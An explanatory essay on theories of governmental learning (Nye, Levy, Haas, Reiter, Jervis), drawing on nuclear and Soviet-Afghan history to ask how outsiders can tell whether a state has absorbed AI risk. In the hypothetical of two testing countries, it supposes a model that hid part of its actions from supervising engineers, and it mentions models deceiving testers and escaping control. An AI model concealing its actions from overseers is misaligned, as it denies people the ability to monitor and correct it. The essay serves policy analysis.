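# Governmental learning and tactical adaptation in foreign policy: how to tell whether a state has absorbed AI risk

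## What it means for a government to learn

In the study of foreign policy, governmental learning is a change in leaders' and officials' beliefs, or in the routines they follow, that comes from experience or new information. Political scientists took up the idea in the 1980s, when they wanted to know whether the American and Soviet governments had come to understand nuclear weapons better or had only become better at competing with them. The difference matters to outsiders trying to predict what a government will do. Officials who have changed their minds about a danger will probably keep their precautions when these become inconvenient, while those who took the same precautions to please an ally or calm voters may well drop them.

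President Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of the old one until someone drafts a better definition, so federal documents will use a different term for the same technologies. The new term alone does not show whether the people who chose it now think differently about what could go wrong.

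"AI risk" covers several dangers, and a government can learn a good deal about one of them and nothing about the others. One is misuse, in which a criminal, a terrorist group or a hostile state uses an AI system to do harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. Another is accidents, in which a system causes deaths or financial losses because it fails or does something its operators did not foresee. A third is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. Racing between states makes all of these more likely, since a government that fears falling behind has a reason to cut its tests short. These dangers mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

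### Simple and complex learning

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) distinguished simple from complex learning, and later writers about nuclear weapons have built on that distinction. Policy goals form a chain in which each goal is a means to the next. A government buys a missile to deter an attack, and deters an attack to keep its territory safe. In simple learning, officials use new information to swap one means for another and leave the rest of the chain alone. In complex learning, they see that parts of the chain conflict and set new priorities and trade-offs. They may realize, for instance, that the missile they bought for safety could tempt the other side to strike first.

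Nye gives an example of simple learning in a footnote. The US Air Force was unsure whether missiles on railway wagons would be safe enough if the trains stood in garrison. After its officers watched the Soviet Union base its new SS-24 missiles that way, they decided that the arrangement might be acceptable. What they learned from an adversary changed a basing plan but not the purpose of the missiles.

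In Nye's account, deeper learning often moves people from "overly simple generalisations" to a more detailed understanding. Naeem Salik (2015) finds this too simple in *Nuclear Learning in Pakistan since 1998*, a study of how the country came to manage its arsenal. He argues that both kinds of learning could begin together and advance at different speeds, and that a state can also unlearn, by adopting policies that contradict a useful lesson it drew earlier.

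### Five nuclear lessons, unevenly learned

Nye tried his distinction on five parts of the US–Soviet nuclear relationship and found different degrees of learning in them.

The most basic lesson concerned the destructive power of nuclear weapons. Both governments knew early on what the weapons could do, but that did not settle what they implied for war. In 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, wrote that there was "no more dangerous illusion" than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. A Soviet lieutenant colonel, Rybkin, warned that rejecting the possibility of victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". Nye quotes both as an example of disagreement within the Soviet establishment. He also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought that American caution might owe more to officials' moral and public-relations sensibilities than to any fear of escalation.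 On that reading, restraint is poor evidence that officials had absorbed the lesson about destructive power.

Control problems concern weapons that might go off by accident or without authority, and crises that leaders might be unable to contain. Nye points to the hotline between Washington and Moscow and to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a warhead. The locks are especially relevant because a government that fits them has accepted that its own weapons can endanger it. Much of the learning came from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Salik counts the hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 among its results.

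Nye knew the problem of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, first-hand because he had helped make the Carter administration's policy on it. He described that work in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987). In the 1950s, under the Atoms for Peace programme, the United States had exported civilian nuclear technology in the hope that buyers would keep it civilian. By 1977 American officials were trying to stop France from selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium that can be used in bombs. French officials first answered that the sale was legitimate and that cancelling it would damage France's reputation as a reliable exporter. In July Nye showed one of them intelligence on Pakistan's weapons plans, and the official replied, "If this is true, we'll have to change our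 position." Nye credits the French shift to information, not American pressure, though he was a party to the dispute and the United States did press France. If he is right, the French changed their view of Pakistan but not of their own interests, which makes this simple learning with large consequences. On the Soviet side, Nye cites Mikhail Gorbachev's praise in 1985 for the non-proliferation regime as an instrument of peace.

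Arms race stability depends on whether one side's new weapon will drive the other to build more. Nye notes that in March 1970 one US Senate committee asked for a halt to tests of missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and another urged a nuclear arms freeze. The United States began to deploy the multiple-warhead missiles that year. Some senators evidently understood the problem, but the executive branch either did not, or understood it and ranked it below other concerns.

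The last area, deterrent force structure, covers what kinds of weapons, and in what numbers and postures, deterrence needs. It includes the railway missiles and the succession of American strategies that Salik lists, from massive retaliation in 1954 through flexible response and assured destruction to the countervailing strategy of the late 1970s. Salik takes this succession as proof that nuclear learning never stops, but by Nye's test much of it looks like new instruments for the same old purpose.

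Although the learning was uneven, the United States and the Soviet Union drew some of the same lessons. Jeffrey Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, credits Nye with identifying several shared ideas about nuclear weapons that became the basis of a US–Soviet arms control regime.

### Other names for the same line, and lines in other places

Nye noted that Chris Argyris and Donald Schön had already made a similar distinction for organisations in 1978. In their terms, an organisation performs single-loop learning when it corrects an error while keeping its norms and objectives, and double-loop learning when its members also revise the norms and objectives that produced the error. The usual example of single-loop learning is a thermostat, which switches the heating on whenever a room falls below the set temperature, while people decide whether to change that temperature.

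Ernst Haas, who studied international organisations, distinguished "adaptation" from "learning", and many writers treat his distinction as equivalent to Nye's. Feroz Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, for example, report that some scholars in their project said "adaptation" where others said "simple learning", meaning a change in means but not in overarching goals. Haas's own test was stricter. As Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov explains in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, an actor adapts when it changes its behaviour in response to events without questioning its underlying values or its beliefs about cause and effect. It may even adopt different ends and still only be adapting, so long as its beliefs about cause and effect do not change.

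So the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a government gives up trying to conquer a province and settles for raiding it. An observer who looks only at goals may report deep learning, because the government's goal has shrunk. But if its leaders still think that only force works on their neighbour, Haas would call the change adaptation. His test is more useful for judging a government's beliefs about a danger, because it concerns the beliefs themselves. It is also harder to apply, because leaders state their goals in speeches and plans more often than their beliefs about cause and effect. Salik concedes that in most practical situations the line between adaptation and learning will be subjective.

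*Threats, Institutions, and Nuclear Learning*, a study of India's path to the bomb, uses "adaptation" more loosely to mean piecemeal responses to outside pressure, with nobody checking whether the means fit the ends. A government that reasons carefully about better tools for an unchanged goal would be adapting by Haas's definition but not by this one. In what follows, "tactical adaptation" means a change of behaviour or language that serves unchanged goals and leaves beliefs about cause and effect unquestioned.

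By 1991, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found the vocabulary so confusing that he distinguished five uses of the word "learning". The examples from AI policy are hypothetical.

| Use of "learning" | What has to change | An example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neorealist | The rewards and penalties that a state faces, and its policy with them | A government tightens its rules because a trading partner threatens to shut out untested models |
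| Belief system | What policymakers hold to be true, from tactics up to basic goals | Ministers come to think that a model can deceive its testers |
| Cognitive structural | How policymakers think: more considerations, better connected, with some awareness of their own reasoning | A minister who spoke only of winning can now explain what speed costs in safety, and the reverse |
| Organisational and political-cultural | The habits and shared assumptions of agencies | Procurement officers ask for test results as a matter of routine |
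| Efficiency | The fit between means and ends | A testing institute catches the same faults in half the time |

In the neorealist sense of learning, a state only has to notice that its incentives have changed. Nye allowed for this sense when he wrote that states adjust their behaviour to changes in the payoff matrix, the table of gains and losses in game theory. He reserved a fuller sense for cases in which new knowledge leads a state to redefine its national interest. Tetlock warned that many claims that policymakers did or did not learn rest on inferring their thoughts from their words, a problem that applies to all five senses.

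### Knopf's three questions

In a 2012 article on nuclear learning, Knopf reduced the disputes over the concept to three questions that anyone who uses the word "learning" has to answer. He thought no single set of answers suits every purpose.

In everyday speech, "learning" implies that the new belief is true. Jack Levy's definition requires a change of belief through the interpretation of experience, but the new belief need not be true or beneficial. Nye also treated the rightness of a lesson as a matter of judgement, and his example is Nikita Khrushchev. After a US-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the Soviet leader concluded that President Kennedy would respond weakly to any later challenge. On Nye's reading, that conclusion helped to bring on the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Under Levy's definition, Khrushchev's change of belief still counts as learning.

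Khan and Jacobs show that the verdict on whether a state has learned correctly can depend on who gives it. In their view, Pakistan's decision to build short-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield may be correct simple learning about the tactical problem it faced, but the wrong lesson about the larger problem of stability with India, because such weapons can prolong and intensify the rivalry. For AI, the descriptive sense of learning, which counts a lesson whether or not it is a good one, works better. If officials conclude from a serious accident abroad that it is time to overtake a careless competitor, they have learned from it, and an observer who reserves the word for good outcomes will miss the change.

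Does learning touch means or ends? That is Nye's own division, with Haas's complication that a new end can rest on old beliefs.

Only individuals hold beliefs, so Levy preferred to study how individuals learn. Nye thought individual learning important but insufficient, because officials come and go, and new leaders must relearn the same lessons unless the organisation records them in files and procedures. Khan and Jacobs describe how standard operating procedures can preserve a person's lesson after that person leaves. The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that armed forces do this well, citing their rigid routines, their professional biases and the interests of groups within them.

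Salik observes that India and Pakistan both had new leaders by the Mumbai crisis of 2008, and that these leaders acted much as their predecessors had in earlier crises. That could be institutional memory or just habit.

Asking who learns also helps avoid treating a state as a single mind. In the late 1970s, the Carter administration found that atomic energy ministries often controlled other countries' nuclear policy. These ministries were close to their industries and, as Nye put it, thought everything was fine. He helped set up a large international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, partly so that foreign ministries and presidents' offices would have to consider the issue too. Knowledge of AI risk can also be unevenly spread within a government. Engineers at a testing institute may be convinced of a danger that the finance ministry has never heard of. It would then be false to say either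 that the government believes in the danger or that it believes there is none.

### Two governments that test their models

Consider two invented countries, each with a public institute that tests frontier models before anyone may use them widely.

Officials in Country A noticed that faulty models kept coming back after launch, which lost them months. They founded the institute to catch faults early and get models to hospitals, tax offices and the army sooner. They reason that testing makes models dependable, that dependable models can be deployed faster, and that faster deployment gives the country a lead over rivals and so makes it more secure. Testing is a new link near the bottom of this chain. The officials' learning is simple in Nye's sense and single-loop, and Haas would call it adaptation. A larger budget and better scientists would not change this classification.

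Country B started from the same chain. Then its testers reported that a model had hidden part of what it was doing from the engineers who supervised it. Senior officials had valued speed because it brought security, but they concluded that it could also destroy security, since a system in wide use before anyone understands it might do as much harm as a foreign power. They now count their own systems as a hazard, and they accept a slower schedule and the chance that a rival will get ahead. Security is still Country B's highest goal, and complex learning does not require that to change. Speed now ranks lower, and officials have changed their belief about how it affects security, so the case counts as learning under both Nye's test and Haas's.

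The two institutes may look alike from outside, and Country A's testers could find the same hidden behaviour as Country B's. The countries act differently only when a bad test result conflicts with the launch timetable. Country A's officials could then add a software filter and launch on time, while Country B delays. A third country that is short of chips might delay its models as long as Country B does, even if its officials have not changed their minds about anything.

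Suppose next that Country A's leaders begin to justify AI by military superiority instead of economic growth. Their ends have changed greatly, but their beliefs about how a system might slip out of control have not, and Haas would still call this adaptation.

The Carter administration is a useful comparison with Country B. In 1977 it decided against reprocessing plutonium at home, although a plant was partly built at Barnwell, South Carolina, and industry was pressing hard to open it. Nye recalled that officials considered plutonium fuel uneconomic and dangerous, and thought the United States could hardly talk other countries out of something it was doing itself. They had seen a conflict between fuel policy and security policy and reordered their priorities, which is complex learning by Nye's definition. But they were mainly worried about plutonium in other countries' hands, and they abstained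 at home to persuade those countries to do the same. A government can thus learn in the complex sense, and make sacrifices as a result, without coming to see its own plants as the threat.

### The belief under test

It is therefore not enough to ask whether a government "has absorbed AI risk". Knopf distinguishes factual learning, which for nuclear weapons means learning their physical effects, from inferential learning, which means drawing policy conclusions from the facts. Given the same facts, some people concluded that nuclear weapons were too dangerous to keep, others that forces and doctrines must remove any incentive to strike first, and still others that superiority was worth having. States also draw different lessons from the same events. Khan and Jacobs report that after the military standoff of 2001–2002, India concluded that a long mobilisation could force changes in Pakistani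 policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India.

Two inferences about AI should also be kept separate. The first is that AI is dangerous in a rival's hands. This rests mostly on diagnostic learning, a change of belief about the situation or about others' intentions and capabilities. It leads to export controls on chips, secrecy, protection against theft and, above all, speed, because a lead over the rival is itself the protection. The second is that AI may escape anyone's control, including ours. This is causal learning, a change of belief about cause and effect. A lead protects nobody if the leader's own system escapes, so this inference supports limits on what a government itself builds and deploys, and sharing information about failures even with an adversary.

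A government can believe both that AI is dangerous in its competitors' hands and that AI systems may act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways that nobody may be able to stop readily. The United States held similar beliefs about nuclear weapons when it fitted locks to its own warheads while aiming them at the Soviet Union. But the two beliefs favor different policies whenever caution takes time, and a government that holds only the first can talk fluently about AI danger and spend heavily on it while worrying only about its competitors. The belief to test for in the policies of 2025 and 2026 is therefore the second, applied to the systems a government builds, buys or licenses at home as well as to its rivals'. If a rival's laboratory lost control of a system, officials without this belief could see a competitor's setback, while officials who held it would want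 to know how it happened and whether their own laboratories were running anything similar.

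## Why a change of policy does not prove learning

When a government changes its policy after a shock, observers often say that it has learned. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, set out what they would have to show to support that claim. He calls the subject "a conceptual minefield" in his subtitle, and Bishoy Zaki also uses the word "minefield" in *Policy Learning* for research on public policy, where scholars have collected many overlapping ideas under one label.

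Levy defined learning as a change in someone's beliefs, or in their confidence in those beliefs, or as the development of new beliefs, skills or procedures. The change has to come from "the observation and interpretation of experience", as Bar-Siman-Tov quotes him. So a minister who used to suspect that AI models could deceive their testers, and whose experience has now made her sure of it, has learned something even though she holds no new opinion. Interpretation matters because the same event can leave two people with different beliefs. Levy cites research in social psychology which found that people mostly read new events through theories they already hold. The definition does not mention policy. Officials can learn that their present policy is right, which makes them less inclined to change it.

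Levy distinguishes causal learning, which is about cause and effect, from diagnostic learning, which is about the situation and other people. He counts beliefs about the best strategy under various conditions as causal. If a Soviet general decided in the 1980s that the Afghan resistance was stronger than he had thought, his learning was diagnostic. Official Soviet analysts drew a causal lesson from the same war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Lessons of Afghanistan Assure Pullout Will Go On* (November 1988). They had concluded that a militarised Marxist-Leninist party could not establish socialism in a backward country by imposing its rule.

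The Soviet lesson covered only some countries. In Levy's account, a causal belief can be universal or can apply only to certain actors, places or periods. Officials who believe that AI systems may escape control, but only if careless foreigners build them, have learned something about cause and effect and would still see no reason to slow their own laboratories.

### From experience to policy

In Levy's account of how learning reaches policy, officials observe and interpret an experience, change their beliefs, and so come to prefer a different policy. They then have to win enough support for the government to adopt it, and the state's organisations have to carry it out. The sequence can stop at any point, so an unchanged policy is poor evidence that nobody has learned.

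A painful experience sometimes leaves beliefs unchanged. Bar-Siman-Tov points out that four Arab–Israeli wars between 1948 and 1970 did not lead either side's leaders to reconsider the conflict, but the 1973 war did. He cannot say whether the cost of that war, its indecisive result, the leaders' sensitivity to losses or Henry Kissinger's mediation made the difference. Beliefs may also change without changing preferences on the question an observer cares about. Levy thought Americans had probably learned more from Vietnam about how to fight, and about the need for support at home, than about when to intervene.

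The Soviet war in Afghanistan, which lasted from December 1979 to February 1989, illustrates the later steps. In *Internal Battles and External Wars*, Mendelson (1993) argued that Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from late 1982 until his death in February 1984, had already learned from the war's failures. In Levy's summary of her account, Andropov concluded that withdrawal was necessary but politically infeasible. Anyone who judged the Soviet leadership by its policy would have missed this, since 1984 was the deadliest year of the war for Soviet troops, with 2,343 dead.

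Georgii Arbatov, who had worked for Andropov, told interviewers years later about a review of the war, but Mendelson treats Andropov's motives as ambiguous. He may have thought the fighting wasted resources the army would need for a war against the West in central Europe, in which case he had changed his mind about one war but not his view of the world.

Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985 but did not announce the withdrawal from Afghanistan until February 1988. A History News Network article on the film *Charlie Wilson's War* quotes him on the difficulty. The Soviet Union could leave quickly and blame his predecessors, he said, but a million of its soldiers had passed through Afghanistan, apparently in vain. "So why did those people die?" he asked. Even after the decision, some of those who had to carry it out opposed it. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, said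 on television in December 1991 that senior commanders had tried to stop the withdrawal as late as 1988. Mendelson reports the charge but treats the commanders' role as a matter of debate.

Organisations can also keep lessons from reaching their leaders. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge, who studied American policy in Central America and asked why Washington had not learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. One reason he gave was that subordinates put themselves at risk if they told the truth.

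### Other reasons for the same change

A government can also act as though it had learned when nobody's beliefs have changed. The size of a policy change does not show whether beliefs changed. In *Changing Course*, Hermann (1990) ranked changes in foreign policy from small adjustments of effort, through new means and new goals, to a new orientation towards the world. He thought leaders, bureaucracies, domestic upheavals or outside shocks could drive any of these. American policy in Vietnam changed at the level of goals. The US government came to doubt that South Vietnam could hold out, and chose to accept the South's defeat rather than send combat troops back.

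Levy uses **structural adjustment** for a policy change that responds to altered incentives or constraints without any change of belief. He avoided the word "adaptation" because biologists use it for learned behaviour. One common account explains the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan this way. The United States raised its aid to the resistance from an average of $50 million a year in 1980–1984 to $630 million in fiscal year 1987, and between September 1986 and August 1987 the fighters received 863 Stinger and Blowpipe anti-aircraft missiles. The missiles might have made the war too expensive for Moscow without changing what anyone there believed about the world.

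Mendelson found that Soviet deaths in Afghanistan were already falling before most of the missiles arrived, from 2,343 in 1984 to 1,868 in 1985 and 1,333 in 1986, and that Soviet commanders had also changed their tactics by then. This weakens the argument that the missiles forced the change in policy, but not the argument that economic need did. The political scientist Stephen Meyer thought that Gorbachev needed a calmer world to revive the economy, and called his new thinking on security "more a product of instrumental necessity than of military-strategic enlightenment". An observer can't tell learning from adjustment until the pressure eases. Officials who have only adjusted will then tend to return to the old policy. Those who have learned have a reason to keep the new one, although habit can also keep a policy in place.

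In Bayesian models, a person revises a probability by a fixed rule whenever new evidence arrives. The evidence therefore determines what the person ends up believing, and an explanation based on the evidence gains little from including the belief. For this reason, Levy considered Bayesian updating closer to structural adjustment than to learning. Learning adds most to an explanation when people who faced the same events came to believe different things.

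A government's policy can change because its members are replaced, even if no individual has changed his mind. In Gorbachev's first year in office, eight men joined the Politburo, the party's ruling body, all with ties to him or Andropov. By the end of the Communist Party congress in early 1986, 125 of the 307 members of the Central Committee were new. Following the individuals who stayed can show whether anyone changed his mind. Hermann gives examples of leaders who reversed themselves in office, among them Anwar Sadat, who fought Israel and then flew to Jerusalem, and Richard Nixon, who had long seen communism as a single aggressive movement and then opened relations with China. Replacement can't explain these reversals, though Sadat and Nixon may still have been adjusting to new circumstances.

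Hermann also reports Kal Holsti's comparison of eight countries that realigned their foreign policies. Holsti and his colleagues rated the personality and perceptions of decision-makers a powerful explanation in seven of the eight, while the next most frequent factor, non-military threats, was rated as highly in only four. This is good evidence that it matters who governs and how they see the world, but weaker evidence for learning, because a new leader with fixed opinions would get the same rating as a sitting leader who had changed their mind.

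**Shifts in domestic power** can change policy even if the leaders and their beliefs stay the same, because the people they depend on have changed. Hermann notes that a government may adopt a foreign policy to set itself apart from its opponents or to escape defeat. If so, the policy should change when the coalition does, and leaders' private opinions should stay the same.

Mendelson explains the Afghan withdrawal by both learning and politics of this sort. Soviet specialists published criticism of policy in the Third World in 1976 and 1978, before the invasion. Viktor Kremenyuk, deputy director of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, told her that the institutes had also advised the leadership since the 1970s, in reports that were "very polite and restrained". The critical ideas were available early, but they became policy only when the specialists had access to leaders who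 cared about the subject and controlled the agenda. Levy noticed a further difficulty, which is that leaders can pick experts who already agree with them. If a president appoints an adviser who fears loss of control and then slows AI development, the president may have shared that fear before the appointment and learned nothing from the adviser.

**Imitation** is harder to tell from learning, because people do learn from others. Levy recalls Bismarck's remark that fools learn by their own experience and wise men by other people's. *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023) treats separating learning from mimicking as one of the main challenges for empirical research. It also gives a common definition, by Dietmar Braun and Fabrizio Gilardi, in which policymakers learn when new information lets them update their beliefs about a policy's effects. The evidence to look for is therefore officials'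 interest in those effects. A government that copies a respected neighbour's AI testing institute can do so without knowing whether the institute has found anything. Officials who had learned from the neighbour could say what the institute found, and would probably have left out the parts that failed. Learners also notice policies that failed elsewhere, which give an imitator nothing to copy.

### Lessons that come after the choice

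Leaders often cite history to defend what they have already decided. American and British leaders invoked the "lessons of Munich", the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, over Korea, Suez, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. Jack Snyder argued that Harry Truman cited Munich to justify his policy, while Levy thought that Truman had really drawn the lesson. Two scholars who knew the case well could not settle the question from Truman's words.

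Lebow, in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, calls rewriting history to justify a lesson "a blatantly political exercise", but adds that serious historical work often has political motives too. So a speaker who has a political motive for citing a lesson may still believe it. Levy quotes David Robertson's observation that people use lessons as leverage "where facts are contested, values are complex, and partisan differences are sharp", and infers that leaders would use history instrumentally more often in security policy than in foreign economic policy. AI policy fits Robertson's description well, so there is reason to be cautious when a minister names an incident as the cause of a new law.

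Dates can help show whether learning came before a change of policy. The Los Angeles Times published the Soviet lessons in November 1988, nine months after Gorbachev announced the withdrawal. He may have believed them for years, but a list published that late cannot show that he did.

Another test is whether the lesson explains the details of the decision. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam through the comparisons officials made with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu, where France lost its war in Indochina. Officials could have used either Munich or Korea as a pretext for sending troops. But Korea also carried a warning, because China had entered that war as American forces neared its border. Khong argued that this memory helps to explain why President Johnson's government escalated gradually and rejected heavier attacks. George Ball,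 the under secretary of state, reasoned from the French defeat and opposed escalation. A story made up afterwards to sell a decision seldom explains why officials rejected similar options.

### Why wrong lessons count

Etheredge built accuracy and effectiveness into his definition of learning. Levy left them out because he wanted to explain changes of policy, and mistaken lessons cause many such changes. An observer who didn't count mistaken lessons as learning would have no word for what happened in those cases. Accuracy is also hard to judge at the time, since the results of a new belief may appear much later or never. Ernst Haas agreed with Levy and wanted to banish "intelligence, effectiveness, and therapy" from the discussion.

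Levy also rejected the requirement that learners think in a more complex way than before, which is part of the cognitive structural sense of learning that Tetlock listed. Complexity of thought is difficult to measure, and Levy thought doing so would take a great deal of time and data. Learning can also make a person's thinking simpler. A strategist might give up an intricate theory of limited nuclear war for the plain belief that any nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and few people would deny that she had learned something.

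Levy does not count a state's response to changed payoffs as learning, though Nye had allowed that it was learning in a loose sense. Levy also gives no special standing to Nye's complex learning, in which officials see that their goals conflict and set new priorities. He treats it as one of many possible results of experience, and in his view a government that comes to see fewer conflicts among its goals has learned just as much.

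Levy's test can establish that an AI incident changed a government's beliefs, but the new belief might be that the country must win the race whatever the risk. To predict what the government will do when caution conflicts with its other goals, an outsider also needs to know whether the lesson changed its priorities, which is what Nye's test covers. Moscow brought its soldiers home from Afghanistan, yet in 1990 it was still sending the government in Kabul between $250 million and $400 million of aid a month, according to press reports that Mendelson cites. By Nye's test, the means had changed and much of the goal had survived. The two approaches are compatible if Levy's is used to judge whether learning took place and Nye's to judge how far it went. Nye did not require learning to be an improvement either. He and Robert Keohane wrote in 1987 that one "need not identify [learning] with morally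 improved action".

A lesson can be deeply institutionalised and still be wrong. In 1807 the British navy seized the fleet of neutral Denmark at Copenhagen. Levy quotes J. Steinberg, who held that memories of the raid "seeped into men's perceptions", and the raid influenced German decisions for a century. The lesson outlived everyone who witnessed the raid, so it was about as well institutionalised as a lesson can be. But a single raid during the Napoleonic Wars was weak evidence of what Britain would do to a great power in peacetime. Levy thought this typical, and wrote that inferences from experience often influence policy far more than the rules of evidence would justify.

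### A test on small powers

Most research on learning follows a few cases closely. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, used statistics instead to study why small powers in the twentieth century chose in peacetime either to ally with a great power or to stay neutral. He reasoned that leaders learn only from events of great impact, such as world wars, and that they draw simple lessons about which policies succeed or fail. He therefore expected a country that had stayed neutral and out of the last world war to remain neutral, and one that had been neutral and invaded to look for an ally. He also tested a second version, in which each country learned from the experience of all small powers. He points out that this would be the less biased way to learn, since one country's experience may be a fluke.

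The rival explanation was Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, in which states seek allies when they face a threatening power. Reiter measured threat by geography and military balances, using military spending figures from Correlates of War, a standard dataset on armed conflict. He counted neutrality as a failure if an enemy had invaded. He judged alliances by comparing the population a country lost in the war with what it gained in the peace settlement, a measure he called crude. He did not treat a small power as having chosen neutrality if it wanted an alliance and no great power was willing. Because a country's alliances change little from year to year, he sampled the years at intervals instead of counting each one as new evidence.

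Reiter found that a small power's experience in the previous world war explained its later choices very powerfully, while the level of threat had only marginal effects. He tested the other variables by removing them and measuring how much worse his model fitted, using twice the difference between the log likelihoods, which express how probable each model makes the actual data. Removing four of them worsened the fit by 5.39. If those four had no real effect, a loss at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in four. Removing everything except the two learning variables worsened the fit by 14.8, which would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, so the other variables together carried some information. But the effect of threat may have been the opposite of what Walt's theory predicts, with more threatened countries less likely to seek allies.

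The publisher's description of Reiter's 1996 book on the same subject, *Crucible of Beliefs*, claims that leaders "ignore the level of international threat", which is stronger than the article's finding. The book's opening puzzle illustrates the theory well. Reiter asks why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. Germany had invaded the three that joined during the Second World War, but not the three that stayed out. Norwegians and Swedes lived through that war as neighbours and came to opposite conclusions about neutrality.

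The test has limits that matter when applying it elsewhere. Reiter assumes that the latest world war wipes out the influence of all earlier ones, which keeps the model workable but is probably too simple. Belgium, which Germany had invaded in 1914 despite its neutrality, made a military accord with France in 1920 and then broke off the alliance in 1936, mainly because of domestic politics. Neither version of the learning theory can explain that. Most of the other countries that did not follow their own experience were not democracies, a pattern that Reiter called curious. That pattern makes the result a doubtful guide to China, and since the study covers small powers, it is not a safe guide to the United States either. The study's formative events were also world wars, so on this theory an AI incident that killed nobody might be too small for most governments to learn from.

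A more basic limit is that Reiter observed experiences and choices but not the beliefs that should connect them. Armies invade countries that lie in their way, and such a country may want allies because of its location alone. His measures of threat deal with part of this problem, but an unmeasured difference between exposed and sheltered countries would look the same as learning in his data.

### Finding the belief

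If beliefs distinguish learning from rival explanations, researchers need direct evidence of what policymakers believed and when. Dusko Doder and Louise Branson reported that Gorbachev told a Canadian minister in May 1983 that the invasion of Afghanistan had been a mistake. If they are right, he held this opinion almost two years before he took power and did not invent it to justify the withdrawal. But their book came out in 1990, after the troops had left, and the remark was off the record. A memorandum from 1983 would be much better evidence.

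Levy also recommends comparing people whose experiences differed, such as politicians in and out of power, officials in different ministries, or firms with more and less exposure to the world economy. If outside pressure explains a change of policy, people who faced the same pressure should change position at about the same time, whereas if experience explains it, those who went through the event should change first. Levy suggests extending Khong's study by asking which American officials were the first to give up on a military solution in Vietnam as the war went on. For AI, one could compare a ministry that had to clean up after an AI system broke into its networks with one that only read about it. The comparison would be imperfect, because ministries also differ in their interests.

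In process tracing, which Alexander George developed for case studies, researchers go through a decision step by step and look for evidence that each event led to the next. Mendelson did this for Afghanistan. She interviewed participants and observers in Moscow between September 1990 and January 1991, and tried to use only what at least one other source corroborated. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet armed forces, reportedly told the political leadership that he opposed the invasion. Arbatov confirmed this, and his confirmation is more credible because the two men were not on speaking terms. But Yakovlev accused Akhromeev, among other commanders, of resisting the withdrawal. Both accounts could be true, since an officer can oppose starting a war and also oppose leaving it on bad terms. If they are, Akhromeev's opinion of the invasion would not have predicted what he did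 in 1988.

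## How much a sign of learning should count

Mendelson could interview Soviet officials about a war that had already ended. Someone who wants to know what a government believes about AI today cannot read its cabinet minutes and has to rely on speeches, budgets, rules and reactions to accidents. Each of these can be an indicator, meaning evidence outsiders can observe about whether a government's beliefs have changed, but some indicators deserve more weight than others.

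### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked how states judge each other when each has reason to mislead. He distinguished signals from indices. As Jack Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis* (2000), states can send signals of their intentions "on the cheap", while indices are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". A minister's promise to test AI models is a signal, since a minister who plans no tests can make the same promise. The number of engineers on the public payroll who know how to test a model is closer to an index, because the government can't do the testing without them.

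Snyder says that scholars now usually call the two "cheap talk" and "costly signals", though the match is not exact because an index need not be costly. Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how leaders and intelligence agencies judge adversaries, gives the example of riots. A leader who thinks that governments start wars to distract their people will read unrest in a rival country as a warning, and the rival is unlikely to stage unrest for effect, but a colleague who rejects that theory of war will learn nothing from the same riots. The value of an index therefore depends on the quality of the observer's theory about what it indicates.

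### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is any statement, sincere or not, that a speaker can make without risking or giving up anything. On the strict view, as Yarhi-Milo describes it, observers should ignore cheap talk because governments with good and bad intentions could say the same thing.

The strict view assumes that talking carries no risk for the speaker, which often isn't quite true. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), points out that a threat made over one issue can damage relations on many others. Governments that care little about the issue therefore have a reason not to threaten, so a threat carries information even if making it does the government no direct harm. Similarly, a minister who tells AI companies that their products may escape control risks a quarrel if the ministry depends on those companies for investment and software, so ministers who did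 not believe the warning would have less reason to give it.

Talk can also change the speaker. In the laboratory games reported in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter 2011), costless threats deterred opponents in early rounds, and players who had made a threat became more eager to fight. People who study AI policy might therefore watch whether officials who warn of a danger later act on it, even if they had no firm belief at first.

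A costly signal is an act so expensive or risky that a government would be unlikely to take it without holding the belief it signals. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to send one. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, and it ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. Leaders who make a public commitment tie their hands because voters may punish them for backing down, a penalty political scientists call audience costs.

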